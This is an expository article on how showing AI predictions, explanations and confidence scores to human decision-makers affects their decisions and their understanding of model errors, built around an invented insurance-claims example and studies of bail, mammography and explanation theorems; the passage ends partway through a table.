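# Showing Model Outputs to Human Decision-Makers: Effects on Decisions and on What They Learn About Model Errors

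## The decider, the model and the three things to be understood

In AI-assisted decision-making, a person (the decider) looks at a case, sees what a computer model predicts or advises, and makes the final decision. Hospitals, courts and insurers often prefer this arrangement to full automation because the law requires human approval, because the stakes are too high to go without it, or because the decider may have information that the model lacks.

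A model can show the decision-maker very little. HealthDay's *AI Support Improves Breast Cancer Detection Accuracy in Mammography* describes a study in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of them with breast cancer, with and without an approved decision support system. The system gave a suspicion score from 1 to 100 for a region of the image, and the radiologist still did the reading.

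In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge at a first hearing decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature or require cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a randomised trial there of the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that turns age and criminal history into risk scores. For a random subset of cases, the judge saw three scores (for missing a court date, for a new crime and for a new violent crime) and an overall recommendation of signature release or cash bail.

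Another decider is the person who asks a chatbot whether a landlord may keep a deposit and acts on the reply. The output here is prose that mixes advice with reasons.

Suppose an insurer has 100 claims, 50 fraudulent and 50 honest. A model labels each one "fraud" or "honest" and is right on 80 claims, 40 of each kind. A claims handler working alone is right on 70 claims, 35 of each kind. Nobody at the insurer knows which 20 of the model's labels are wrong.

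### The task, the model and the gap between them

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, distinguish three things a decider might understand. The task function, *f*, is the true rule linking each case to its correct answer. The model function, *g*, is the rule the model uses to turn a case into a prediction. Model error, *z*, indicates whether the two differ on a given case: *z*(*x*) = 1 if *f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*), and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues also call *f* the task decision boundary and *g* the model decision boundary.

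Each claim can be plotted as a dot on a chart, with the sum claimed on one axis and the age of the policy on the other. A dashed line, *f*, separates the claims that really are fraudulent from the honest ones. A solid line, *g*, separates the claims that the model labels "fraud" from the rest. The model gets the cases between the two lines wrong. In the claims example, twenty dots lie there, of which ten are frauds that the model clears and ten are honest claims that it flags. The lines must cross somewhere because the model makes both kinds of error.

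With two possible answers, any two of the three quantities determine the third. If the model labels a claim "fraud" and the handler knows the label is wrong, the claim must be honest. This no longer holds with more answers. Someone who learns that the model named the wrong one of five possible causes of a fire still has four to choose from.

Two defendants with identical records may behave differently after release, so the record determines only a probability. Chen and colleagues allow for this and say that all three quantities can be read as probabilities. They concede that the ideas of a model boundary and a model error still need a lot of work for generated output. These ideas apply well enough to a chatbot's reply that amounts to yes or no, but not to a page of legal advice with one bad paragraph.

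### What the decider believes, and how researchers measure it

The decider has a belief about each of these: which claims are fraudulent, how the model will label them, and where the model goes wrong. Chen and colleagues write these beliefs as *f*ᴴ, *g*ᴴ and *z*ᴴ, where H stands for human. They use "understanding" to mean how close each belief is to the truth.

The decider's beliefs draw on task intuition and private information. Task intuition is whatever the decider already knows or believes about the task, right or wrong. A handler who thinks that round sums point to fraud has a task intuition, even if they don't. Private information is a fact about the particular case that the decider has and the model lacks, such as that a claimant changed their story on the phone. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, gives the examples of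 a defendant's remorse or a gang tattoo. It adds that judges also respond to noise, including their own fatigue. (The review writes *f* for the machine's rule and *g* for the judge's, so the letters are easy to confuse.)

Researchers can't observe a belief directly, so they infer it from behaviour. Chen and colleagues reviewed 32 studies that tested people's understanding of models, and knew of no quantitative behavioural measure outside their three categories.

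Researchers most often measure understanding of *f*. They show the participant the case and the model's output, ask for a final answer, and count how many final answers are correct. To measure understanding of *g*, they usually hide the output and ask the participant to guess it. Some change a detail of the case and ask whether the prediction would flip, or ask which feature weighs most. A handler who can guess the model's label on 90 claims out of 100 knows *g* well, even if some of those labels are wrong. For *z*, researchers check whether participants accept the model's correct predictions and reject its wrong ones.

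When the prediction is on the screen and there are only two answers, rejecting it means giving the other answer. Chen and colleagues point out that one number then measures both final accuracy and error-spotting. This is convenient, but it makes the number hard to interpret. A handler who accepts every label scores 80 on final accuracy despite spotting none of the errors.

Many studies also ask people how well they understand the model. Chen and colleagues leave out these self-reports, with some reason. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of over 100 papers, warns that self-rated and tested understanding do not always agree, and that people can overestimate how well they understand a model.

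All of these measures can target a single case or the rule across cases. Case-level ("local") understanding is knowing the answer, the prediction or the error on one claim. Overall ("global") understanding is knowing the pattern, for instance that the model flags nearly everything filed within a month of the policy's start. Showing the output makes case-level understanding of *g* perfect, because the handler can read the label. It may do little for overall understanding, which is often what people need. For example, a developer who learns only that the model failed on one claim doesn't know how far the fault extends.

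How much a label reveals also depends on the task. Lai and colleagues divide tasks by where the correct answers come from. In emulation tasks, such as naming the topic of a text or sorting claims into fire, theft and water damage, people already know the answers, and engineers build the model to reproduce human judgment. In discovery tasks, such as detecting fraud or predicting what a defendant will do after release, the answers come from a process outside human judgment, and people do not reliably know them.

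A handler who sees the label "theft" on a claim about a burst pipe knows immediately that the model is wrong, because the handler already knows *f* and can see *g* on the screen. The handler can't tell as quickly whether the label "fraud" on a plausible claim is wrong. Chen and colleagues treat emulation and discovery as ends of a range, and the same profession can involve both. In Lai and colleagues' example, checking a heart rate against an existing standard is emulation for a doctor, while finding prostate cancer on an MRI scan is discovery.

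### Reliance and performance

Reliance is how often the decider's final answer follows the model. Suppose the handler, with the labels on screen, finally agrees with the model on 88 claims: 72 of the 80 where it is right and 16 of the 20 where it is wrong. Reliance is then 88%. Over-reliance, which means following the model when it is wrong, is 16 out of 20. Under-reliance, which means rejecting the model when it is right, is 8 out of 80. The final score is 72 correct acceptances plus 4 correct rejections, or 76.

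Agreement overstates influence, because people often agree with a model by coincidence. In the Dane County trial, the judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 24.5% when the judge had, so most of the agreement would have occurred anyway. Some experiments avoid this problem by recording the decider's own answer before showing the model's output. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analysed readings of knee MRI scans by 12 radiologists who gave a diagnosis, saw the output of a simulated AI system and then gave a final diagnosis. In 284 readings the radiologist's first diagnosis was wrong and the AI was right, and the radiologist switched to the right answer in 46 of them.

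Over-reliance can be severe among experts too. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a test set of 60 mammograms, including 14 on which the AI missed a cancer. With such false-negative suggestions, the median reader found 39% of cancers, down from 71%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

Augmentation means that the decider scores higher with the model than alone. Complementary performance, which some researchers call synergy, means that the decider with the model scores higher than either does alone. The handler who scores 70 alone and 76 with the model has achieved augmentation but not complementary performance, because the model alone would have scored 80.

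Real experiments fall on both sides of that line. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) describe one with two tasks, spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying images of birds. Both tasks used people from the same pool, the same interface and a model of the same accuracy. The table shows those results alongside the knee scans and the invented claims.

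| Task | Person alone | Model alone | Person with model | Augmentation | Complementary performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims (invented) | 70% | 80% | 76% | yes | no |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | yes | no |
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | yes | yes |
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | yes, barely | no |

The relevant comparison depends on the alternative. If the law requires a human decision, it may be reasonable to ask only for augmentation. But if the organisation could let the model decide alone, a result like the one for hotel reviews means that involving a person made the decisions less accurate.

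To beat 80, the handler must reject more wrong labels than right ones, but in the example the handler rejects 4 wrong labels and 8 right ones. Campagner and colleagues call this condition human correction. They prove that when the model is more accurate than the person, and the final decision always keeps an answer they agree on, complementary performance occurs exactly when the condition holds. So improving on a stronger model requires some understanding of *z*, at least enough that an override is more likely to be right than wrong.

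Deciders might acquire that grasp from outcome feedback, meaning that they learn the correct answer after deciding. The handler would get this feedback if an investigator reported a verdict on each claim the next morning. Many workplaces provide only part of it. For example, a judge who imposes cash bail never sees what the defendant would have done if released on a signature. Ben-Michael and colleagues discuss this difficulty as the selective labels problem.

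### Two questions that can come apart

Showing a model's output to a decider raises two separate questions. The first is how it affects their decisions, and the second is whether they learn where the model is wrong or how the task works.

A good answer to the first question is weak evidence about the second. Suppose a handler copies every label. The score rises from 70 to 80, which is a clear case of augmentation, but the handler has learned nothing about the 20 errors because they look just like the 80 correct labels on the screen. Chen and colleagues also argue that an output can reveal only what *g* contains. If the model goes down, the score drops back to 70, and the handler is no better able to tell an auditor which labels are wrong than on the first day.

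Conversely, after a few months another handler may be able to guess nearly every label before it appears, yet still decide each claim exactly as before. That handler has learned a lot about *g*, but this learning has not changed their final accuracy.

Researchers have studied the decisions far more than the learning. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effects from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People did about half a standard deviation better with the AI than alone. In the much smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, the combination did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these estimates do not establish what happens to learning or skill retention.

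Most of the underlying experiments gave people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, most of which predate the spread of generative AI. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice and no outcome feedback. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave outcome feedback in any condition, and only three of those tracked how people's use of the model changed from one case to the next.

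## Work out what an output can tell the person who sees it

In most of those experiments, participants saw cases and model outputs but never the correct answers. Chen and colleagues argue that people in that position can learn about the model from its predictions and any explanations shown with them. But people without intuitions about the task cannot use these outputs to find out where the model is wrong, or to understand the task better than the model's rule allows.

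Chen and colleagues' argument is about the most a perfectly rational decision-maker could get from a display. It leaves out psychological biases, so real people may get less.

### The causal diagram

Chen and colleagues present their argument as a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. One half contains the facts about a case: the case itself (*X*), the correct answer (*Y*), the model's prediction (*Ŷ*) and whether the prediction is wrong (*Z*). An arrow runs from *X* to *Ŷ* through the model function, *g*. The task function, *f*, connects *X* and *Y* by a dashed line without an arrowhead, because they make no assumption about which causes which. The correct answer can shape the case, as when a fraudster's plan shapes the claim form. Arrows run from both *Y* and *Ŷ* to *Z*.

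The other half represents the person. Arrows run from task intuition (*H*) to the three beliefs *f*ᴴ, *g*ᴴ and *z*ᴴ, which produce the person's answers on the current case. Task intuition doesn't include general skills, such as reading a heat map or changing one's mind in response to evidence.

Under d-separation, a standard rule for reading such diagrams, learning one quantity gives no information about another if what you already know blocks every path between them. In the basic diagram, only the case itself connects the two halves, so once you know the case, the person's answers give no further information about the correct answer, the prediction or the error.

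That looks odd for a claims handler who is right 70 times out of 100 unaided, because this success means that their task intuition matches *f* to some extent. The basic diagram has no link for this match. Researchers who want the link must add it as an explicit assumption, and much of the diagram's value is in requiring them to do so.

### What showing the prediction changes

Chen and colleagues represent a display with an operation they call *show*, which adds an arrow from a quantity to a person's belief about it and deletes every other arrow into that belief. When the insurer shows a label, the handler's belief about the label matches it, whatever the handler would have guessed.

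Causal diagrams already had a standard operation, *do*, which represents an experimenter setting a variable to a chosen value. *Show* changes what the person knows and leaves the label as it is. It also differs from ordinary conditional probability, because a handler's answer comes from a different process when the label is on the screen than when it isn't. Researchers therefore can't simply infer how handlers answer with the label from data on how they answer without it.

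What a person knows about a single case then depends on whether the task is emulation or discovery and whether they can see the prediction.

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| **Emulation task** | Knows the answer; must guess the prediction and the error | Knows all three |
| **Discovery task** | Must guess all three | Knows the prediction; must guess the answer and the error |

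In an emulation task, an explanation adds nothing about the individual case beyond what the label shows, as with the burst pipe claim labelled "theft". It may still help someone understand the model as a whole. Chen and colleagues give the example of developers who used explanations to find misleading features in a topic classifier and improved the classifier by removing them.

In a discovery task such as fraud detection, the person sees the model's label but must still judge what the correct answer is and whether the model has made an error. Either judgment could influence the other. Suppose two handlers both reject the label "fraud". The first read the file, judged the claim honest and inferred that the label was wrong. The second noticed something suspicious about the label and inferred that the claim was honest. A researcher who records only their final answers can't distinguish these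 two cases.

Chen and colleagues point out that a display that improves decisions may have taught people when to trust the model, or may have directly improved their grasp of the task. Researchers often conclude the first, but they cannot tell which from the data without further assumptions. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) raises a related problem with experiments that found clearly wrong explanations can harm performance. Because researchers measured the joint accuracy of person and model, the harm could come from a change in trust or reliance, with no change in how well anyone understood the model.

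### The two theorems

In this literature, an explanation is extra material that indicates how the model reached its prediction. It might highlight the feature that weighed most, present similar past cases, or give a small change to the case that would flip the predicted label. Chen and colleagues observe that existing methods compute all of these from *g*. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods, score the importance of each feature by fitting a simpler model that imitates *g* around the case. Counterfactual methods look for a similar case on which *g* gives a different answer. None of these methods uses *f* or *z*, so *g* is the only one of the three core functions that is a parent of the explanation (*E*) in the diagram.

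Theorem 1 is that explanations can improve a person's understanding of *g* when the prediction is hidden and the person has to guess it. Without an explanation, the guess and the prediction are independent for any given case. But the explanation and the prediction both come from *g*, so seeing the explanation gives the person some information about the prediction. For example, a handler who learns that the age of the policy weighed most on this claim can better guess the predicted label. The theorem holds for both emulation and discovery tasks.

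Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Why not both?* (2023), participants answered nine multiple-choice questions about a model after working with it. Those who had seen explanations understood the model better and were better at simulating its behaviour, even though the explanations contained no explicit information about how to do that.

Theorem 2 shows that without task intuition, explanations cannot improve a person's understanding of *f* or *z* beyond what the prediction already provides. The proof first establishes that, given the case and *g*, the explanation is independent of both the correct answer and the error, because it is connected to them only through the case and the model. It then establishes that *g* offers no better approximation to the correct answer than its own prediction. A person without task intuition can therefore do no better than follow the predicted label,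 whether or not they also see the explanation.

Corollary 2.1 applies this to performance. If such a person can at most follow the model, they can match its score but not exceed it, so complementary performance in a discovery task is impossible without task intuition.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who understands no English and has to pick out fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that most influenced the model doesn't help, because the alien can't read them. It may learn that certain words go with the label "fake", but not whether they should. It also couldn't sort English texts by topic, which is a standard emulation task for someone who reads English. So whether a task counts as emulation depends on the person as well as the task.

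Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) reach a similar limit in *Explanations are a Means to an End* by considering an idealised decision-maker who knows exactly how cases, predictions, explanations and correct answers are statistically related, and who always takes the best action. An explanation computed from the case and the prediction does not help this decision-maker, who could already work out everything in it from those two. The prediction does not help either if the decision-maker can see every input the model used.

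An explanation doesn't help the alien, which knows too little, or the ideal decider, which knows too much. Most real people fall between the two, with relevant knowledge that they have not fully applied to the case, and an explanation may help them apply it. Guo and colleagues therefore describe their result as a complementary account of the role of intuition.

### A novice with 100 claims

A new claims handler who has no idea how fraudulent claims differ from honest ones can only guess when working alone, and gets about 50 of the 100 claims right. If the same handler sees the labels and follows every one, they get 80 right.

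That is a large gain, but the novice can't improve on it. Each label appears 50 times and is wrong 10 times, so the risk of error is 20% whichever label is shown. Even if the novice knows this figure, they have no reason to doubt one label more than another.

If the novice reverses ten labels at random, about eight of them will have been right, so the score falls from 80 to 74. An explanation doesn't help the novice find the wrong labels either. If the screen shows that the age of the policy counted most, the novice still doesn't know whether a policy's age has anything to do with fraud.

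The novice needs a reason even to follow the model, because the word "fraud" on a screen doesn't show that the model is more accurate than a coin toss. The novice must rely on a manager's statement that the model is right 80 times out of 100, or on a general belief that insurers don't buy useless software. The manager's figure compares *g* with *f*, and someone had to look up the correct answers to produce it. Chen and colleagues recommend adding this kind of information. They treat a reported error rate as a basic way to include *z* in what the person sees, since explanations of *g* leave *z* out.

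### Repeated cases

So far we have considered one case at a time. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues extend the diagram over time, so that what a person sees in one case affects the intuition they bring to the next.

In emulation tasks, a developer debugs a model by generalizing from single errors. If the model labels several fire claims "theft", the developer may notice that they all involve burnt-out cars, and can then judge how far the fault extends and whether it needs fixing. Chen and colleagues regard this generalization as the key open question for emulation tasks.

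In discovery tasks, seeing repeated predictions can improve a person's understanding of *g*. After a few hundred claims, the novice may have a good idea of what the model tends to flag. But Chen and colleagues argue that the person's beliefs about *f* and *z* cannot improve beyond *g* without some task intuition to combine with what they see.

The qualification "beyond *g*" matters because a person can learn a lot about the task without exceeding the model. Suppose the novice eventually guesses the model's label correctly on 90 claims out of 100, and misses at the same rate whether that label is right or wrong. If the model then becomes unavailable and the novice answers with their guess of its label, they will get about 74 claims right: 72 where the guess matches a correct label, and 2 where it differs from a wrong one. That is far better than the original 50, but the novice has also learned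 most of the model's mistakes and cannot tell which they are.

Repetition does not help the novice with *z* either. Someone who never sees a correct answer has no examples of errors to generalise from, however many labels they see.

Experiments also become harder to interpret over time. Chen and colleagues note that the causal relationship between people's trust and their accuracy may change from case to case, and that researchers may be unable to identify it. It would help to assume that people's mental models stay the same throughout, but that assumption is awkward in a study of whether people learn.

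### The way out: relevance and mechanism

One obvious way around the theorems is for the decider to know something about the task. Chen and colleagues describe two kinds of task intuition that an explanation can prompt the decider to use.

*Relevance* is about which features should matter. People recognise that the word "Chicago" should have no bearing on whether a hotel review is fake, or that a defendant's race should not be used to predict reoffending. If the explanation highlights such a feature, they may reasonably doubt the prediction. *Mechanism* is about how a feature affects the answer. Someone may agree that education is relevant to reoffending but believe that more of it makes reoffending less likely. If the model predicts that a defendant will reoffend because the defendant is well educated, this person has reason to think the model is wrong.

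In the diagram, the explanation now has an arrow to *H*. The person already had the intuition, but could use it to find errors only after seeing from the explanation what the model had relied on. If the resulting suspicion is correlated with *Z*, the person has learned something about the error. Because they can also see the prediction, they have learned something about the correct answer too.

Whether reversing labels helps depends on that correlation. Suppose a handler finds the explanation absurd on 10 of the 100 claims and reverses those ten labels. If 7 of the ten were wrong, the score rises from 80 to 84. If the handler's intuition is no better than chance, only about 2 will have been wrong, and the score falls to about 74. A handler who believes that round sums point to fraud could do even worse.

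Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) questions how often this proposal works. They agree that an explanation sometimes exposes a serious fault, such as when a model diagnoses lung cancer from a CT scan but highlights something outside the lung. They think this is rare for two reasons. First, a model can be wrong for a plausible reason. In their example, a model labels a film review positive and highlights a sentence praising the special effects, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. Second, a model can be right for a bad reason, and a person who notices this may reject the correct answer.

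There is less evidence on how people use their intuitions. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) had participants think aloud as they made decisions with explanations, and identified several types of intuition from what they said. Think-aloud data can't isolate the effect of each type. The researchers also warn that people who are not thinking aloud may pay less attention to explanations, especially when little is at stake.

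Explanations might also give people new intuitions. In one widely used dataset, the word "Chicago" is a reliable sign of a fake hotel review. Chen and colleagues give two reasons. People who invent a hotel stay tend to leave out specific details, so they fall back on the name of the city. The fake reviews in this dataset also came from online workers writing about hotels in Chicago. A reader who worked out the first reason would learn something about lying that applies elsewhere. But the explanation highlights the word without giving a reason, so a reader might conclude only that "Chicago" is suspicious, which is a quirk of the dataset.

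### The income experiment

Chen and colleagues also tried to take people's intuitions away in an experiment. They recruited 242 adults in the United States through the online platform Prolific and asked each of them to judge whether eight people earned more or less than $50,000 a year. Each profile gave only a level of education and an age. Participants also saw an AI prediction and a highlight on the feature that had supposedly mattered most. The researchers chose the predictions and highlights themselves, rather than using a real model, to control how well these fitted people's intuitions.

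The profiles shown to 136 participants named the features as education and age. The other 106 participants saw "feature A" and "feature B" with values such as 0.85 and 0.13. Seventy of the 136 held the intuitions the researchers had in mind: that education matters more than age (relevance), and that income rises with both (mechanism).

Every profile set the two features against each other by describing either someone in their mid-twenties with a master's degree or someone in their late forties who had only been to middle school. The table gives the results for the 70 participants with the expected intuitions, who each saw two profiles of each type.

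| Prediction | Highlighted feature | Intuition that the display fits | Agreement with the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What education would suggest | Education | Relevance and mechanism | 90.71% |
| The opposite | Age | Mechanism only | 25.00% |
| The opposite | Education | Relevance only | 22.14% |
| What education would suggest | Age | Neither | 83.57% |

A participant who ignored the highlights and judged everyone by their education would produce the same big drops in the middle rows, so the drops don't show that explanations matter. Chen and colleagues make this point and use it to show how the diagram is useful.

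The fair comparison is between the first row and the last, where the predictions are identical and only the highlight differs. Agreement was 90.71% (127 of 140 answers) when the highlight fitted people's intuitions and 83.57% (117 of 140) when it did not (*p* = 0.017), so the highlight had a small effect. Even when it contradicted both of their intuitions, people usually accepted the prediction, presumably because they would have given the same answer anyway.

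Chen and colleagues' other main result is that participants who saw anonymised features agreed with the model 70.64% of the time, against 54.32% for those who saw the real feature names. They conclude that people without strong intuitions over-rely on AI predictions.

These figures conflict with an appendix table that breaks agreement down by type of profile. In that table, the anonymised group averages about 45%, which is lower than the other group. The mistake is more likely to be in the appendix, because the percentages in the main text correspond to whole numbers of answers (599 out of 848, and 591 out of 1,088), while none of the anonymised percentages in the appendix corresponds to a whole number out of 106 people. Still, the direction of the result depends on which figures are correct, so it would be unwise to put much weight on it until someone has checked the data.

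Even if the main text is right, the comparison is hard to interpret. Half of the predictions contradicted what education would suggest, so a participant who judged purely by education would agree with four out of eight. The 54% is therefore largely a result of the design. The two groups also read different instructions. The anonymised group read that a neural network had combined education, age and many other factors into features A and B, which may have made the predictions seem more authoritative.

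"Over-reliance" is also a strange description of what the anonymised group did, because the study reports how often people agreed with the model, not how often they were right. Chen and colleagues' own argument implies that someone with no task intuition does best by following a reasonably good model. Without reported accuracy, the experiment also illustrates the framework but does not test the theorems, which are about how often people can be right.

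*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* cites this work as a reason to avoid images in experiments on whether explanations help people understand a model. Participants can rely on what they already know about the objects in a picture, which is harder with a table of numbers or a time series.

### Where the premises fail

When a display helps someone beat the model, one of the premises behind Theorem 2 is usually false. Most often, it is the premise that the decider has no task intuition. Very few people lack this intuition entirely, as the alien does, and surprisingly little knowledge can be enough for a display to help them beat the model.

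In Fok and Weld's main example, a model gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a maze has a path from entrance to exit, and explains a "yes" by drawing the path. A person can then check the answer by tracing the line to see whether it crosses a wall, instead of having to solve the maze. The drawing can prove that the answer is correct even though it comes entirely from the model.

This is compatible with Theorem 2, because knowing what counts as a path through a maze is a kind of task intuition. But it shows that the theorem is about information, not effort. The picture of the maze contained everything needed to answer the question, but the person hadn't done the work. An explanation that adds no information in Chen and colleagues' sense can still save someone so much work that they correctly answer questions they would otherwise have got wrong.

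What the system draws also matters. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits and ask which is nearest. They expect that drawing the shortest path to the model's chosen exit would not help much, since the person would still have to find the other two paths. Drawing the shortest path to all three exits would let the person compare them. Even in the original maze, a drawn path is better for confirming the model's answer than for refuting it. A line that goes through a wall shows that the explanation is bad, but a valid path might still exist elsewhere.

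Fok and Weld argue that explanations lead to complementary performance only insofar as they let people verify the answer. They list 29 tasks from earlier experiments. Explanations allowed verification in five, and people achieved complementary performance on all five. They also achieved it on three tasks where the explanations didn't allow verification, but showing the prediction and a confidence score had also been enough there. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification.

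Guo and colleagues dispute the general claim. A statement of the model's overall accuracy doesn't let anyone verify a particular answer, but a doctor who learns from it that the model is unreliable may make better use of what they know about the patient. This seems right, and it fits the claims example, where the novice couldn't verify any individual label but needed the 80% figure to know that following the labels was worthwhile.

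Private information also lets a person get past the limit. If a claimant changed their story on the phone, the handler has evidence about the claim that did not pass through *g*. To use it, the handler still needs some task intuition, in this case that honest claimants rarely change their story. It is also common for the model to use records that the handler can't see, such as the claimant's policies with other companies. Its label then gives new information even to a perfectly rational handler.

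The argument also depends on nobody revealing the correct answers. That condition fails when there is outcome feedback, because each verdict from an investigator is direct evidence about *f* and, when seen with the label, about *z*.

The restriction to predictions that can be simply right or wrong also matters, because a chatbot's output may contain things that did not come from the model. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, a system answers the question of where Albert Einstein was born with "Ulm" and highlights the relevant sentence in an encyclopedia-style article. A reader who trusts the article can confirm the answer, because the evidence comes from the article and not from *g*. A tenant who asks about a deposit can do much the same if the chatbot quotes the law and the tenant looks it up. Otherwise, the earlier limit still applies, since an invented clause looks much like a real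 one to someone who doesn't know the law.

Chatbots can also state general rules about a task. A novice who asks what fraudulent claims have in common may get a good answer and learn a great deal from it in a minute. The novice can therefore learn more than from a label alone, but still needs some other source of knowledge to find out which rules, if any, are false.

The remaining premise is that the prediction is the best available from *g*. This premise can fail by luck. Suppose the model's errors come from odd exceptions to an otherwise sound rule. A novice who learned only the rule would score higher than the model. But nothing on the screen would show that this had happened, and a novice who missed *useful* exceptions would have had the same experience.

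The premise can also fail because a label is only a summary of what the model computes. When a fire has five possible causes, the model may rate its second choice nearly as likely as its first, and an investigator who can rule out the first would want to know the second. When there are only two possible answers, the second choice is obvious from the label, but the model usually still computes a score that the label omits.

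### Confidence scores

Many systems display a confidence score beside the label, such as "fraud, 90%". This looks like a counterexample to Theorem 2 because the score comes from the same model as the label, yet it can rank cases by how likely the label is to be wrong, which seems to be information about *z*. The resolution proposed here extends Chen and colleagues' framework and is not one of their results.

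Suppose the model gives 60 of its labels a score of 90% and the other 40 a score of 65%, and that the scores are calibrated, so that labels with a score of 90% are right 90% of the time. Then 54 of the first group and 26 of the second are right, for the same total of 80. The novice now faces a 10% risk of error on each label in the first group and 35% on each in the second, instead of 20% on every label. The 40 labels with the lower score contain 14 of the 20 errors.

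The novice now understands *z* better, but only because they also know something about how the scores relate to the truth. Without that knowledge, they couldn't conclude anything from seeing "90%" and "65%", because a badly built model could be wrong *more* often when its score is high.

The score is useful because the person who sees it knows that it is calibrated. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) uses the standard definition, under which a model is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives a probability *p* of a positive answer, the true proportion of positives is *p*. Calibration therefore depends on the correct answers, which are given by *f*. The score comes from *g* and is not enough to establish calibration, so somebody at the insurer must have compared past scores with investigators' verdicts.

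On this reading, Theorem 2 still holds but rules out less than it appears to. The insurer has to check the calibration only once. After that, the novice can learn something about the risk of error from every new score, as long as the claims and the model stay roughly the same.

The novice's final answers, however, do not improve. A label with a score of 65% is still more likely to be right than wrong, so the novice's best policy is to follow every label and get 80 right. A calibrated score can therefore improve the novice's understanding of errors without changing the novice's decisions.

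An experienced handler might hope to do better by following the confident labels and deciding the 40 unsure claims alone. This works only if the handler is more accurate than the model on those 40 claims, which the model's scores don't show. If the handler gets 28 of them right, the combined total is 54 plus 28, or 82 correct. But claims that are hard for the model may be hard for people too. If the handler gets only 20 right, the total is 74, which is worse than following the model throughout. In both cases, the handler could be right on 70 of the 100 claims overall, and the model's scores could be equally well calibrated.

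Suppose a person and a model both give calibrated probabilities, and a fixed rule turns the two probabilities into a yes or a no, for example by averaging them or by trusting whichever party is more confident. Peng and colleagues prove that unless the rule essentially always defers to the same party, it will do worse than the *less* accurate of the two in some situations. This is because a probability that is calibrated on its own may not be calibrated once you also know what the other party thinks. Among the cases where the person disagrees, the model's 95% predictions might be right far less than 95% of the time.

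The one exception is when a calibrated handler is completely sure that a label is wrong, in which case it is always safe to let the handler override it. This suggests a limited role for the handler, who follows the model except when the model has made an obvious mistake, such as confusing two claimants with the same name.

Peng and colleagues argue that calibration is not enough for anything more ambitious. Some methods of combining opinions rely on the parties' errors being independent, but nobody can guarantee that for a person and a model looking at the same file. The alternative is to use data on how the two sets of judgments relate to the truth. The insurer would need a record of past claims that includes the model's label, the handler's own answer and the investigator's verdict for each claim.

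## Estimate how much there is to gain before showing anything

The insurer can use such a record to work out the most that the labels could add, and it makes sense to do this before showing them to any handler. If there is little to gain, no screen design will help, and the insurer will learn nothing about the design from a disappointing trial.

### The rational benchmark

Guo and colleagues start from a decision task with four parts: the actions the decider can take, the possible states of the world, a utility function that scores each action in each state, and the prior probability of each state. In the claims task, the decider can call each claim fraudulent or honest, half of the claims are fraudulent, and each correct call scores one point.

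The decider also sees signals, such as the claim file, the label or an explanation. Guo and colleagues imagine a rational agent who knows how often each signal goes with each state, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Its average score is the rational benchmark:

R(V) = E over signals *v* of [ max over actions *a* of E( *u*(*a*, *s*) given *V* = *v* ) ]

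No one who sees only the same signals can beat this benchmark on average. The value of information is the benchmark minus R(∅), the best score possible for someone who sees no signal and so must treat every case alike.

Calling every claim honest scores 50 out of 100. An agent who sees only the model's labels follows them and scores 80, so the labels add 30 points. An agent who sees only the handler's answers scores 70, so the answers add 20. If the handler were right on only 30 claims, the agent would still score 70 by reversing every answer. The benchmark therefore measures how much information the answers contain rather than how often they are right.

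The value of a signal also depends on the utility function. In Guo and colleagues' example, a doctor scores 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for a biopsy on a healthy patient, and a fixed score between 0 and 1 for not doing one. If that fixed score is 0.5, a biopsy is worthwhile only when disease is more likely than not. A test that raises the probability from 20% to 40% is useless in that case, because the doctor wouldn't do a biopsy either way. If the fixed score is 0.3, the same test leads the doctor to do a biopsy.

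### Why a perfect decider gains nothing

Guo and colleagues' result that an explanation is useless to an ideal decider is their Proposition 1. With *X* for the features of the case, *Ŷ* for the prediction and *Z* for the explanation, it reads:

R(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = R(*X*, *Ŷ*)

The proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. One signal is a garbling of another if someone could produce it from the other without learning anything more about the truth. A smudged photocopy, for example, is a garbling of the original page. Blackwell showed that a garbling is never more useful than the original, whatever the decision. Software computes the explanation from the case and the prediction, so the explanation is a garbling of those two, and adding it cannot make them more useful. Adding it cannot make them less useful either, because anyone who has all three can ignore the explanation. The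 case and the prediction are therefore worth the same with or without it.

Corollary 1 applies the same reasoning to the prediction, which is a garbling of the model's inputs. If *X* includes all those inputs, then R(*X*, *Ŷ*) = R(*X*).

Corollary 1 applies to someone who extracts all the information in the file, unlike Chen and colleagues' bound, which applies to a novice who can extract none. Suppose the best possible use of the 100 claim files would give 92 correct answers, and the model uses only those files.

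| Decider | Score alone | Best possible score with the labels | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice without task intuition | 50 | 80 | 30 |
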